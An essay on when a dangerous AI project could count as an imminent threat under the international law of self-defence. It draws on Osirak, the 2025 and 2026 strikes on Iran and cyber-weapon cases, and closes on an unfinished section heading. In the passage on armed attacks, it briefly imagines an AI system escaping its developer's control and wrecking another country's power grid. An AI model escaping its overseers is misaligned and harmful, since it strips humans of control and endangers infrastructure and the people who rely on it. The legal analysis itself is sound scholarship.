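# When would a dangerous AI project become an imminent threat? The stages of development and the law of self-defence

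## What is an imminence window, and what would it have to contain?

International law forbids states to use force against one another but makes an exception for self-defence. Some states and lawyers hold that a state may defend itself before it is attacked if the attack is imminent. An imminence window is the period when a threatened state knows enough to act, has a legal ground to do so, and can still prevent the harm.

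Lawyers developed their ideas of imminence with armies, missiles and terrorists in mind. Writers on AI policy have since raised the same problem about AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI development could upset the balance of power between states. Their main concern is superintelligence, which they define as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which a state that makes a reckless bid for superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. In a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the notes to Article XII treat narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort for stopping a rogue project once diplomacy has failed, and add that the force should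 end when the threat is gone.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, though, and the rogue project may well be in a state that stayed out. Anyone who bombed a data centre there would need a justification from general international law. Self-defence is the obvious candidate, but it raises a problem of timing. A company that buys chips or trains a model on them has not attacked anyone, but if outsiders wait until the harm begins, it may be too late to stop it.

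### The ban on force and the exception

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars member states from threatening or using force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations. The Charter contains two explicit exceptions. One is force that the Security Council authorises. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, can each veto this, so a state that feared an American or Chinese project could hardly count on the Council's approval. The other is Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs".

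Lawyers have argued over that last clause since 1945. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, sets out the case for reading it literally, so that a state must suffer an attack before it may respond. A literal reading gives states a clear rule, keeps threats that have not yet matured before the Security Council, and avoids a spiral in which states pre-empt each other's pre-emptive strikes. Opponents argue that the word "inherent" preserves the right of self-defence as it stood before the Charter, which covered attacks that were about to happen. They add that no state able to prevent an attack would wait to be hit first.

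The older right goes back to the *Caroline* incident of 1837, which Jeremy Wright, then the UK's Attorney General, recounted in his *Attorney General’s speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies* of January 2017. In December 1837, militia under Royal Navy command crossed from British Canada into the United States and seized the *Caroline*, a steamboat that American sympathisers had taken over to help a Canadian rebellion. The raiders set the boat on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls, and two people died. In the correspondence that followed, the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that a state pleading self-defence must show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming", with no other means to choose from and "no moment for deliberation".

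Nearly every discussion of imminence starts from that sentence, although it fits the purpose badly. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, points out that the raid may have been a response to an attack already in progress. Webster's formula also does not contain the word "imminent", and its adjectives describe the *necessity of defending oneself* rather than the attack. Wright's speech applied Webster's words to the attack, which O'Meara calls incorrect. This matters because a need to act can be instant while the attack is still some way off.

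Many states reject anticipatory self-defence altogether. The Non-Aligned Movement, whose 120 members make up 62 per cent of the world's states, has declared that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted".

According to Deeks, the literal reading was a minority view by 2015, and O'Meara finds a growing academic consensus for a limited right to act against imminent attacks. Several UN reports also endorse such a right, but the International Court of Justice has twice declined to express a view. O'Meara considers state practice still inconclusive, so a government that relies on imminence is invoking a right whose existence is disputed, apart from any question about its limits.

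Authors use the same labels for different things, so the terms need defining. *Anticipatory self-defence* here means force that a state uses before an attack it says is imminent. *Preventive force* means force against a threat that may arise later, and most states and lawyers hold it unlawful. The main question is then where one ends and the other begins, which depends on the meaning of "imminent".

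### Three readings of "imminent"

Imminence has no authoritative legal definition. Under the narrowest reading, the strict temporal test, an attack is imminent only when it is about to begin. Deeks gives the example of an enemy about to launch missiles. The defender must be virtually certain that the attack will come, and of its time, place and author. Deeks quotes the legal scholar Matthew Waxman, who gives two reasons for such a demanding test: a state that has to wait for a specific attack is more likely to try everything else first, and the adversary is more likely to have shown its true intentions by then. But the test permits force only very late. Michael Doyle, whom Deeks also cites, finds virtually no use of force in history that meets the *Caroline* conditions. Against a cyber attack that lands within moments of its launch, the conditions would come close to requiring a state to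 be hit before it could respond.

The last-window test drops the demand that the attack be close in time. A state may act at its last chance to defend itself, if the adversary has the capability and has decided to attack. The best-known statement comes from the American lawyer Michael Schmitt, whom the law blog Opinio Juris quotes in *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law*. Schmitt listed three elements in 2022:

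- the adversary has the capability to mount an armed attack;
- the adversary has decided to launch one;
- the defender must act now or lose the opportunity to defend itself effectively.

Schmitt wrote that force is preventive and unlawful if any of the three elements is missing. Under the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of the law of cyber warfare that Schmitt edited, the third element depends on whether failing to act at that moment would leave the state unable to defend itself when the attack starts.

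The test is looser about time, since an attack may be months away, but stricter about intention. In an earlier formulation, Schmitt required that the aggressor had "irrevocably committed itself to attack" and that the attack was almost certain. In Deeks's example, a state may strike another's store of nuclear weapons if it has concrete intelligence that the owner is about to hand them to a terrorist group, but not if it has only a general worry that the owner might do so someday. This reasoning loosely resembles a 1997 judgment on a Danube dam project, in which the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril could be "imminent" once its arrival was certain and inevitable. That case concerned a different branch of law, however, and O'Meara relays a warning against applying it to self-defence.

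Opinio Juris lists at most four states that support the test (the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia and probably Israel), in a post written after the June 2025 strikes on Iran had divided lawyers over it. Four states against 120 is a weak basis for a rule of customary law, which requires a general practice that states accept as law. But three of the four are among the world's more active military powers, so the test is a better guide to how force is used than the count suggests.

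The third reading, the factor-based test, treats timing as one consideration among several. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles in 2012 after detailed discussions with government lawyers from several states. The eighth lists what a state should weigh, and does not claim to be complete:

- the nature of the threat and how immediate it is;
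- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would form part of a continuing pattern of armed activity;
- the scale of the attack and the damage it would do if nobody stepped in;
- the likelihood of later opportunities to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

Wright adopted the list for the UK in the 2017 speech, and the United States and Australia have also adopted it. Wright turned the factors into questions for the British government to ask, including how certain the attack is, how soon it could come, and "Could this be our last clear opportunity to take action?" On this view, a government need not know the exact target or date, so long as it has a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an attack is imminent. Wright also said that the UK does not claim a right to use force "to prevent a threat from materialising in the first place".

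Nobody has said how much weight each factor should carry. This is the central problem for AI, because the enormous scale of the feared harm favours acting early, while the disputed probability that any given project will cause it favours waiting. If scale can make up for low probability, the test might permit force very early. In a passage that Deeks quotes, Christopher Greenwood, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, argues similarly that an attack with weapons of mass destruction can reasonably count as imminent where a conventional attack would not. Deeks replies that in these cases the defender also knows least about the adversary's capacity and intent. O'Meara is firmer, and rules out force against latent threats, however grave.

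There are two further doubts about the list. Bethlehem wrote it to deal with terrorist groups, and O'Meara finds it unclear whether the three governments mean it to apply between states. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* argues that Wright's speech conflated two very different interpretations of imminence and left the British position less clear than before. O'Meara's solution is to treat imminence as another name for necessity once a government weighs all these circumstances. The test is then whether force is the only reasonable option left against an attack that the defender has positively identified.

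### Would the harm be an armed attack?

Self-defence is a response to an armed attack, and the analysis of each stage assumes for argument's sake that the harm people fear from a dangerous AI system would count as one, though this can be disputed. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reserved the term for the "most grave" uses of force. A catastrophe would presumably be grave enough, but intention is a harder problem. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, reports that most commentators think a state breaches the ban on force in Article 2(4) only if it means to use force, and usually only if it means to use it against the state that gets hurt. On that view, a missile launched by a technical fault would not breach the ban. The same might be true of an AI system that escaped its developer's control and wrecked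 another country's power grid. Buchan disagrees and argues for responsibility regardless of fault, and other lawyers deny that an armed attack requires intention. A private company may also have built the system, and lawyers disagree about whether non-state actors can commit armed attacks at all.

Granting the assumption settles how to classify the harm if it occurs, but not whether it will occur or whether anyone has decided to inflict it. Schmitt's second element, the decision to attack, must therefore still be met at every stage, and a developer who intends only to sell software has made no such decision.

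### From chips to release

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers produce these weights through training rather than writing them by hand. They start with more or less random values and have computers process vast amounts of text and other data in batches, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the model's errors. Further rounds of training then shape the model for particular tasks. The whole period of computation is called a *training run*. It takes a lot of *compute*, meaning chips and the processing power they supply, and the largest runs fill data centres for weeks or months.

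During the run, developers regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the current weights, so that they don't lose the work done so far if the hardware fails. A checkpoint is also a working model. Its owner can test it, use it or resume training from it, and so can anyone else who has a copy and enough chips. The project therefore differs from a conventional weapon in that a dangerous ability may exist before the project is finished, and the dangerous object is a file, which people can copy.

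A dangerous AI project passes through five stages. First, the developer acquires compute by ordering chips, securing electricity, and building or renting a data centre. Then it starts the training run. At some point the model may cross a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability set in advance to trigger safeguards or a response. One example is the ability to give real help with making a biological weapon. The crossing happens inside the model, so the developer learns of it only by testing.

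The next stage is *internal deployment*, when staff use the model inside the organisation that built it, before the public has access, if it ever does. They may use it to write software, run experiments and, in the case that worries people most, carry out *automated AI research*, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human involvement. The last stage is release. The developer may offer the model as an online service and keep the weights on its own machines, or it may publish the weights, after which it cannot recall the copies. If someone steals the weights, the result can be much the same.

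In real projects, these stages overlap. Developers keep buying chips while they train, test checkpoints halfway through a run, and may use one internally while a better version is still in training. The stages are best thought of as thresholds, and a project sometimes crosses two in the same week. Each one changes what exists and what an outsider could know about it.

### The measure: S, L, N and R

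Three dates and one length of time are enough to compare the stages. S is the date when a reliable sign of the danger reaches outsiders. L is the date when the facts first satisfy whichever of the three legal tests one applies. N is the point of no return, after which outside action can no longer contain the harm. R is the time a state needs, once it has a reliable sign, to confirm it, try other means, decide and act.

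A response that takes R has to start by N − R if it is to finish before the point of no return. It cannot start before the state has both the sign and the legal ground. The usable window therefore runs

from the later of S and L, to N − R,

and exists only if that interval is positive. Put differently, two conditions must hold together: N − S must be greater than R, and N − L must be greater than R. The first is a demand on intelligence and the second is a demand on law. Better satellites or more spies bring S forward and do nothing for a state that is waiting on L. A more permissive reading of imminence brings L forward and does nothing for a state that has not noticed the project.

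None of the four is easy to determine for an AI project. On S, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on states watching one another's progress, and that reliable observation is harder than its proponents acknowledge. R has a legal component as well as a practical one. O'Meara explains that force is necessary only if peaceful measures have failed or would plainly not work, so a government can shorten R by skipping diplomacy only if it can show that diplomacy would have been hopeless.

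The measure is easier to follow in a case without computers. State A begins to mass its army at the border of state B on day 0. By day 5, B's satellites have detected field hospitals and ammunition stores on a scale that no exercise would need, so S is day 5. On day 28, A's assault units move to their starting lines. The attack is now about to begin, so L is day 28 under the strict temporal test. A's troops cross the border on day 30. B can still stop them until they take the last river line before its capital on day 33, so N is day 33.

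Suppose B needs three days to confirm what it sees, send a final demand, decide and strike. Then N − R is day 30, and B has a usable window of two days, from day 28 to day 30. If B needs six days, N − R is day 27, one day before B has any right to act. B has then watched the army for more than three weeks and still has no window. (B could do much of the checking and arguing before day 28, of course. A state that uses the waiting time well reaches L with less left to do, and R is then whatever part of the response remains.)

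In this example, N falls three days after the invasion starts. This is fairly common in ordinary war, and it makes the literal reading of Article 51 tolerable, because a country with some depth and a quick army can survive the first attack and still defend itself. The literal reading becomes a problem when the first attack decides the war. If A's aircraft could destroy B's air force on the ground on the morning of day 30, N would be day 30, and the strict temporal test would leave B no time to defend itself, even with the shorter response time. The textbook case is Israel's attack on Egypt's air force in 1967, after Egypt had massed forces on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran. Deeks notes that a number of scholars class it as anticipatory self-defence, and that Israel met little criticism for it in the Security Council or the General Assembly.

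Massed troops are good evidence that a government can attack, but much weaker evidence that it has decided to, since governments also mass troops to bluff or bargain. From late 2021 Western intelligence agencies saw indications that Russia might attack Ukraine. They made their conclusions public and passed the intelligence to Kyiv, but many people there still struggled to accept that Russia would invade. A sign that is clear to one government may not be reliable enough for another to act on.

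### How would a state know its last chance?

Under the strict temporal test, L depends on the attack, so the defender looks for evidence that it is about to start. Under the last-window test, L depends on N, which creates a difficulty that doesn't depend on the quality of the defender's legal advice.

Assume that the adversary has the capability and has made the decision, so that only Schmitt's third element is in doubt. Force becomes lawful when waiting any longer would forfeit an effective defence. An effective response can begin no later than N − R. On the tightest reading, the first lawful moment, L, is therefore also N − R, and the usable window has no length. The test is useful only if the last chance is a period, as the word "window" suggests. If that period has length *d*, the window opens at N − R − *d* and closes at N − R.

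Now suppose B's analysts can say only that N, the point of no return, lies somewhere between day 26 and day 36. R is three days and *d* is four. If the true date is day 26, B has to begin by day 23. If it is day 36, the last window does not open until day 29, and a strike on day 23 would be six days too early to be lawful. B therefore has no day on which it can be certain that a strike would be both soon enough and lawful. Such a day exists only if the range of possible dates for N, which is ten days here, is no longer than *d*.

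A reasoned estimate of N is enough under the law. The *Tallinn Manual* refers to what a state could reasonably expect, and Wright, borrowing from an earlier set of principles, asks for assessments "in good faith and on the basis of sound evidence". Staff officers can make such an estimate for an army because they know how fast a division moves, how much fuel it burns and how long it takes to bridge a river. For a kind of project that nobody has yet carried to the point of catastrophe, any estimate of N rests on theory and extrapolation, and experts' ranges can differ by far more than any plausible *d*. A government that plans around the earliest date in the range will be acting on what might happen, which is close to the definition of preventive force, but if it waits for N to become clear, the date may already have passed.

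The factor-based test eases the problem somewhat. Bethlehem's fifth factor concerns only the likelihood of later opportunities, so a state needs just a rough probability, which it can weigh against the other four factors. But Wright asked whether this *could* be the last clear opportunity, and when N is unknown, that could be true on almost any day from the day the chips arrive. On such a day, the test restrains a state only through Wright's other requirement, clear evidence that somebody is planning and directing an armed attack.

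## What have states and lawyers said about striking a weapon that is still being built?

An AI model that is still in training may not yet have the abilities people fear. That makes it hard to justify stopping it by force under the last-window test, because Schmitt's first element requires that the adversary can already mount an attack. The same problem arises with nuclear programmes. Israel has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria and, together with the United States, nuclear sites in Iran. None of the three countries had a nuclear weapon when it was attacked. The arguments over those strikes are the closest thing to a precedent for attacking an unfinished AI system.

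### The Osirak reactor, 1981

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel called the raid anticipatory self-defence. Its prime minister, Menachem Begin, also made what lawyers would now call a last-window argument, that Israel had to act before the reactor was running because bombing it after that would have spread radioactivity over Baghdad.

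Every member of the Security Council, including the United States, rejected Israel's argument and voted for Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) quotes the American reasoning that there was no evidence Iraq had launched an attack or was planning one, and that military capacity alone, even the capacity to wipe out another country, was not "a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". This went further than the case required, because Iraq did not yet have that capacity and the United States was saying that even a finished weapon would not by itself have justified the raid.

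Hayward, in *Evaluating the “Imminence” of a Cyber Attack for Purposes of Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2017), reads the resolution more narrowly, as a finding that the Iraqi threat was not imminent rather than a rejection of anticipatory self-defence in general. On that reading, Osirak does not settle whether the right exists, but it is still strong authority against using such a right to destroy a weapons programme when nobody can show a plan to attack.

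Israel kept its policy. In 2007 it bombed a reactor at Al-Kibar in Syria. Many people also suspect that Israel and the United States sent Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010.

### Iran, June 2025

On the night of 12 June 2025, about 200 Israeli aircraft began attacking Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States bombed nuclear facilities on 22 June.

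Iran's nuclear programme was much more advanced than Iraq's had been in 1981. In April, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, had said that Iran held the material for "a few warheads" and was months rather than years from a weapon. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. But in March the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had reported that American agencies still believed Iran was not building a bomb, and that its Supreme Leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme suspended in 2003. According to media reports, Israel had newer intelligence that Iran was about to test the assembly of a weapon. Nobody claimed that Iran already had a bomb, but governments disagreed about whether it had decided to make one.

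Schmitt assessed the Israeli case three days after the attack in *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), published on Articles of War, a blog run by the US Military Academy at West Point. He accepted that the operation failed the strict temporal test, then examined each element of the last-window test.

Schmitt relied on decades of threats by Iran's leaders to destroy Israel as evidence that Iran had decided to attack. Schmitt argued that a government should bear the risk of being misunderstood if it is unclear whether it means its threats, and that a threatened state has more leeway when a mistake could end its existence. Schmitt conceded that Iran had no nuclear weapon, but thought it "not unreasonable" to count the likelihood that Iran would soon acquire one when assessing its capability.

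Schmitt had the most trouble deciding whether this was Israel's last opportunity to act. President Trump had given Iran 60 days to make a deal and Israel struck on the 61st, but American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again on 15 June. The IAEA's finding also had to go to the Security Council, which might have led to more diplomacy. Israel acted too soon unless it was right that talks were hopeless. Schmitt concluded that the claim of lawfulness was "colorable, but not incontestable", meaning arguable.

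Nicholas Tsagourias was more confident, arguing in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025) that the attack met even a temporal reading of imminence, and met the factor-based test more easily. Tsagourias pointed out that Iran and the armed groups it backs had attacked Israel repeatedly, that Iran's leaders had promised more attacks, and that a nuclear strike might leave nobody to exercise the right of self-defence afterwards. Tsagourias also cited principles from the think tank Chatham House, under which governments should consider whether the adversary has weapons of mass destruction or "merely" the material and parts for them. That distinction surely hurts the Israeli case, since Iran had only the material and perhaps some of the parts. In the legal magazine JUSTICE, Zipperstein and Tucker applied Bethlehem's factors and called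 the strikes fully justified.

Marko Milanovic, an editor of the *European Journal of International Law*, reached the opposite conclusion within hours of the first strikes. Middle East Eye quotes him calling the attack "almost certainly illegal". According to Al Jazeera's *Are Israel’s attacks against Iran legal?*, he saw little evidence that Iran had irrevocably committed itself to attacking Israel with a nuclear weapon once it had one. Even if Iran had, he did not see how force could have been the only option left that day. On this reasoning, the strikes would fail even the broadest plausible version of anticipatory self-defence.

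Adil Haque agreed, writing in Just Security of the attack's "patent illegality". He also pointed out that Israel's 17 June letter to the Security Council did not expressly invoke self-defence or Article 51. In the letter, Israel wrote that it had run out of other options and that this was its "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Schmitt's test, however, concerns the last chance to defend against an attack. A state could lose its last chance to keep a rival from getting a weapon years before the rival decides to use it, if it ever does.

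### Did Schmitt loosen the test?

Writing in Opinio Juris, Kevin Jon Heller accused Schmitt of changing the rule to fit the case. *Russia’s “Special Military Operation” and the (Claimed) Right of Self-Defense*, Schmitt's February 2022 post in Articles of War, rejected Russia's claim that it invaded Ukraine in self-defence. It listed the three elements, including the capability to attack, and described preventive force as force that deprives an adversary of its *future* ability to attack. Bombing centrifuges and killing weapons scientists would seem to fit that description exactly. By June 2025, Heller argued, Schmitt required only that Iran would probably have the capability soon.

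Heller concedes that the Russian claim failed mainly because Ukraine had not decided to attack. But capability also mattered. In 2022 Schmitt wrote that even if NATO or Ukraine had decided to retake Crimea, they did not have the forces in place to do it effectively, and "thus, there was no last window of opportunity". In 2025, however, he was willing to find such a window open even though the weapon had not yet been built.

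Heller's deeper objection is that the looser version has no clear limit. "Near-term" could mean a week, a month or a year. The looser version also leaves unclear how likely the acquisition must be, and whether a less destructive weapon requires stronger evidence. Heller expects honest governments to misjudge their rivals' intentions under such a rule, and dishonest ones to use it as a pretext.

On 27 June, Schmitt restated the earlier requirement in Articles of War's *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (2025). He wrote that a state may act only when its adversary "wields the capability" to carry out the attack, and has no right to use force "solely because another State is about to acquire a threatening capability". He did not revisit the Iranian facts. One could reconcile the two posts by stressing "solely", since a nearly complete capability might count when the adversary has also made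 threats and fired missiles. But capability would then be one factor among several, and the last-window test would be hard to distinguish from the factor-based test.

### Secrecy, speed and hidden weapons

Schmitt gave three reasons for counting a capability Iran did not yet have. Iran was working in secret, it could assemble a weapon quickly once it had the parts, and it could then put the weapon underground, where an attack would be unlikely to reach it. All three are about the time available, so they can be tested with the measure from the previous section.

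Suppose a state needs six weeks to respond, and its adversary could hide a finished bomb three weeks after completing it. To succeed, the state would have to start three weeks before the bomb existed. A strict capability requirement, under which the right to act begins only when the bomb exists, would therefore leave the state too little time. Schmitt's argument from speed is strongest in a case like this.

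Moving the legal date back to when the adversary has the material solves that problem but creates another. Iran had held enough material for some time and might have held it for years more without building a weapon. If having the material satisfies the capability element, that element is met throughout the period, and only intention and the last opportunity separate a lawful strike from an unlawful one. A Fair Observer article about the later war describes the general danger that a looser reading turns imminence from a "temporal constraint into a capability assessment". On Schmitt's extended version, the capability being assessed is one the adversary does not yet have.

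Secrecy is a weaker reason. It delays reliable warning, so a defender may reasonably fear that the warning will come too late. But secrecy also hides evidence that the rival has *not* decided to attack. The IAEA's inability to rule out a weapons programme was a good reason to worry and to demand inspections, but it did not prove that there was a decision to attack.

A state that can no longer destroy a rival's weapon may still deter its use or intercept the missile that carries it, so the argument from hidden weapons is wrong to assume that the state can no longer defend itself. Many states live with rivals whose nuclear weapons they could not destroy. The International Court of Justice declined in its 1996 advisory opinion to treat mere possession of nuclear weapons as an unlawful threat of force, so it would be odd if building one were enough to justify an attack. Heller adds that the United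 States has bombs that can reach deep bunkers and weaker states do not, so a rule based on a weapon's immunity from attack might let a weaker state strike earlier than the United States could.

Many of Iran's nuclear facilities were already underground when Israel attacked in June 2025, so something else must explain the timing. Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025), by Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, lists some likely reasons. Israel had damaged Iran's air defences the previous October and wanted to strike before Iran repaired them, and Hezbollah, Iran's main ally on Israel's border, was too weak to retaliate heavily. Israel's defence minister said Iran was "more exposed than ever". A good moment to attack can also be the last effective one if the defences will recover. But the same facts would also make a purely preventive strike attractive, so they can't establish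 whether this was one.

### Four states and the Non-Aligned Movement

Even if Schmitt's reasons were good, states would have to accept the test before it became customary law. Schmitt speaks of a "sea change" in the law after the attacks of September 2001, but Heller counts three states that have declared support for the test, and probably Israel, against the 120 states of the Non-Aligned Movement.

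Tsagourias had already argued that nobody should dismiss the three declared supporters merely because other governments have not said how they read imminence. Heller answers that silence can help create a rule only when it amounts to acquiescence, and that most governments have not been silent. In 2019 the Movement's ministers opposed "the doctrine of pre-emptive attack". Their text does not name the last-window test, so Heller overstates a little when he writes that 120 states have "explicitly" called it unlawful. The members' reaction to the strikes is better evidence of their position. *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, an open letter by international lawyers on Völkerrechtsblog, reports that they condemned Israel's attack of 13 June in the strongest terms.

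Governments on the other side were less explicit. The United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself, but a government can do that without adopting a theory of imminence. Schmitt conceded on 27 June that the test reinterprets the older rule. He thinks states may reinterpret a vague rule when circumstances change in ways its makers did not foresee, provided they act in good faith, respect the rule's purpose and avoid absurd results. The dispute is then partly about who may reinterpret the rule. Schmitt finds it unsurprising that the states most exposed to a catastrophic attack are doing so, but a critic could find it just as unsurprising that the states most likely to strike first are doing so.

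### The 2026 war and the retreat from imminence

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Khachatryan, in *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026), counts nearly nine hundred strikes in the first twelve hours, which killed the Supreme Leader and much of the military command. Iran still had no nuclear weapon. In Just Security, Shany and Cohen wrote that Israel would likely argue both that an attack by Iran had never ended and that new Iranian measures presented a "last window of opportunity".

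This was the second supposed last window to act in less than nine months. Israel's defenders can reply that the June strikes set the programme back and so created a new period in which it could recover. That may be true, but if each strike leads to a new last window, the test can justify a series of strikes without anyone ever showing that an attack was coming.

The American Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, made a different argument on 2 March. He said the United States had expected Israel to attack Iran and Iran to retaliate against American forces, and "we were not going to sit there and absorb a blow". The threat he called imminent came from missiles and drones that Iran already had, so his argument did not justify attacking an unfinished weapon.

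Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) calls this double preemption and finds two faults in it. The first is that Rubio's argument requires two predictions, that Israel would attack and that Iran would then hit the Americans, while acting against a single expected attack requires only one. Someone might have talked either country out of it. The second fault is enough to defeat the argument. A state cannot claim self-defence against the response to an attack that it is helping to carry out, and the United States had planned the operation with Israel for months. If Washington feared Iranian retaliation, it should first have withdrawn its help and pressed Israel to hold back. President Trump also contradicted Rubio's account within hours.

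On 21 April, the State Department's Legal Adviser, Reed Rubinstein, issued the full US legal case, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He relied instead on an armed conflict that had been under way since June 2025 at the latest, and probably for years before. He argued that the June ceasefire had only paused the fighting while the parties negotiated. On this view, a state in a continuing conflict does not have to show before each operation that a new attack is imminent, or even reassess whether force is still necessary and proportionate.

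Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) traced the argument to a 2023 post by the law professor Geoff Corn. Cohen and Shany had proposed a more cautious version for the June 2025 strikes, since they thought a state must keep assessing necessity and proportionality throughout a conflict. Schmitt agreed that Israel and Iran had been at war for some time before June 2025, but thought a sharp change in the fighting, such as an attack on nuclear sites after a lull, called for a fresh justification.

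According to the reply in Just Security, Rubinstein confused two bodies of law. One governs how states must fight once an armed conflict exists, and a conflict can begin with the capture of a single soldier. The other governs whether a state may use force at all. If a state starts a conflict illegally, as Russia did in Ukraine, the existence of that conflict does not make its next offensive lawful. The facts also counted against Rubinstein's argument. Trump had announced the "Official END" of the war in June 2025, and in October the State Department had listed it among the wars the president had ended. Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States between the June ceasefire and February.

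Rubinstein raised imminence only in a footnote, where he wrote that the last effective chance to protect civilians from an Iranian nuclear attack would come "before it obtains a nuclear weapon and the ability to attack with it". This openly drops the capability element, which Schmitt had only loosened. But the footnote states a fallback opinion, so it gives the last-window test limited support. The United States justified bombing an unfinished weapons programme on a different ground, which makes the February strikes poor evidence that states accept that opinion as law.

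The Security Council did not settle whether the strikes of 28 February 2026 were lawful. On 11 March it demanded that Iran stop attacking its Gulf neighbours and Jordan, but did not mention the strikes. The United States had voted to condemn its ally Israel in 1981, but in 2026 it was one of the attackers and held a veto. Khachatryan attributes the omission to that veto, not to a finding that the strikes were lawful.

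### Cyber weapons and the last chance to stop them

A cyber weapon, like an AI model, is software, whereas a reactor is large and takes years to build. In a 2017 study of cyber weapons, Hayward asks when the last chance to stop a weapon occurs during its development.

Hayward uses the last-window test because the strict temporal test is almost useless against an attack that takes effect immediately. A government then has to estimate three probabilities: that the adversary will launch the attack, that the damage will be grave enough to count as an armed attack, and that there will be no later chance to stop it.

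Hayward illustrates this with three examples about the American power grid. In the first, an adversary has announced that it will shut down the grid but has written no code and has no access to the networks. Hayward thinks the United States probably could not lawfully use force, because diplomacy and better network defences still have time to work. In the second, the code is ready, but an agent has to carry it into a power facility on a USB stick. Hayward calls this a close case, since guards might catch the agent. In the third, the adversary has finished the code and is already inside the grid, though nothing suggests it intends to act soon. Hayward says the United States could clearly strike lawfully.

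So the last chance comes late in development, when the code works and the attacker has access to the target or is about to get it. The example of the penetrated grid also shows where Hayward disagrees with Schmitt, who requires the adversary to have decided to attack. Hayward treats that decision as a matter of probability, and seems willing to act on a fairly low probability when the weapon is ready and nobody could stop it after launch.

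More surprisingly, Hayward claims that the gravest cyber attacks are the easiest to foresee. Simple attacks that flood a website with traffic need little preparation and can come without warning, but they rarely do enough damage to count as armed attacks. Destroying machinery is much harder. The attackers have to find a weakness in one particular system, write code for it, test the code and often get someone inside the building. Hayward cites an estimate that Stuxnet would have taken ten people two or three years. Its designers tailored it to an arrangement of 984 connected machines, and little of that work would have been useful against anything else. Such long preparation gives intelligence agencies years to notice signs of an attack. It also means that an attack is often less imminent than it looks when a government first hears of the plan, because new code tends to fail and the attacker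 may be reluctant to use a weapon that works only once.

Stuxnet, Hayward's main example of a grave and laborious attack, is a problem for this argument because investigators discovered it only after a programming error let it spread beyond its target. Outsiders have more chances to notice a long project, but they may still miss it. Hayward's evidence that detection was improving consists largely of American programmes and staffing plans, and Hayward admits that spending money on a problem doesn't necessarily solve it. The labour estimates also date from a time when people had to write the code themselves.

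### From reactors and viruses to AI models

An early-stage AI project looks more like Osirak than like Iran in 2025. The developer may have the facility but not the dangerous product, and outsiders have no evidence that anyone is planning an attack. Under the reasoning the United States gave in 1981, even a finished and dangerous model would not justify force without such evidence.

Schmitt's reasons for acting early apply all too well to AI. Developers can train models in private, a saved checkpoint is usable straight away, and copying the weights to another site could make a strike on the original data centre pointless. A government persuaded by these arguments about uranium would probably accept them about AI, and would feel the same pressure to count an ability the model does not yet have as part of the threat.

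The evidence carries over to AI much less well. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how far a state has enriched it, and physicists know roughly how much a bomb needs. So the head of the IAEA could speak of a few warheads and a matter of months, and people could at least argue about whether Iran's acquisition of a weapon was "near-term". Outsiders may also be able to count an AI developer's chips, but no known number of chips produces a particular dangerous ability, so they can't make a similar estimate from the count.

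It also doesn't show what the model is for. Uranium has fewer civilian uses the more it is enriched, and Stuxnet's code was so specific that analysts could work out what it was meant to break. But the same chips and much the same training text can produce a model that translates documents, writes software or helps someone attack a power grid, and often one model can do all three. Users of a general model can choose a target after it is finished, whereas a cyber weapon's designers have to choose one early on.

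Defenders of the Iran strikes could point to threats and past attacks where the technical evidence was incomplete. Schmitt inferred Iran's decision to attack from what its leaders had said, Tsagourias added the missiles that Iran and its allies had fired, and Rubinstein based the legal case entirely on the earlier fighting. A company training a model in a country at peace with its neighbours would normally have made no threats and carried out no attacks. A state that wanted to bomb the company's data centre could not claim to be continuing an old war, and would have to rely on the theory of imminence that the United States chose not to use.

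## Is a large purchase of chips or a new data centre enough?

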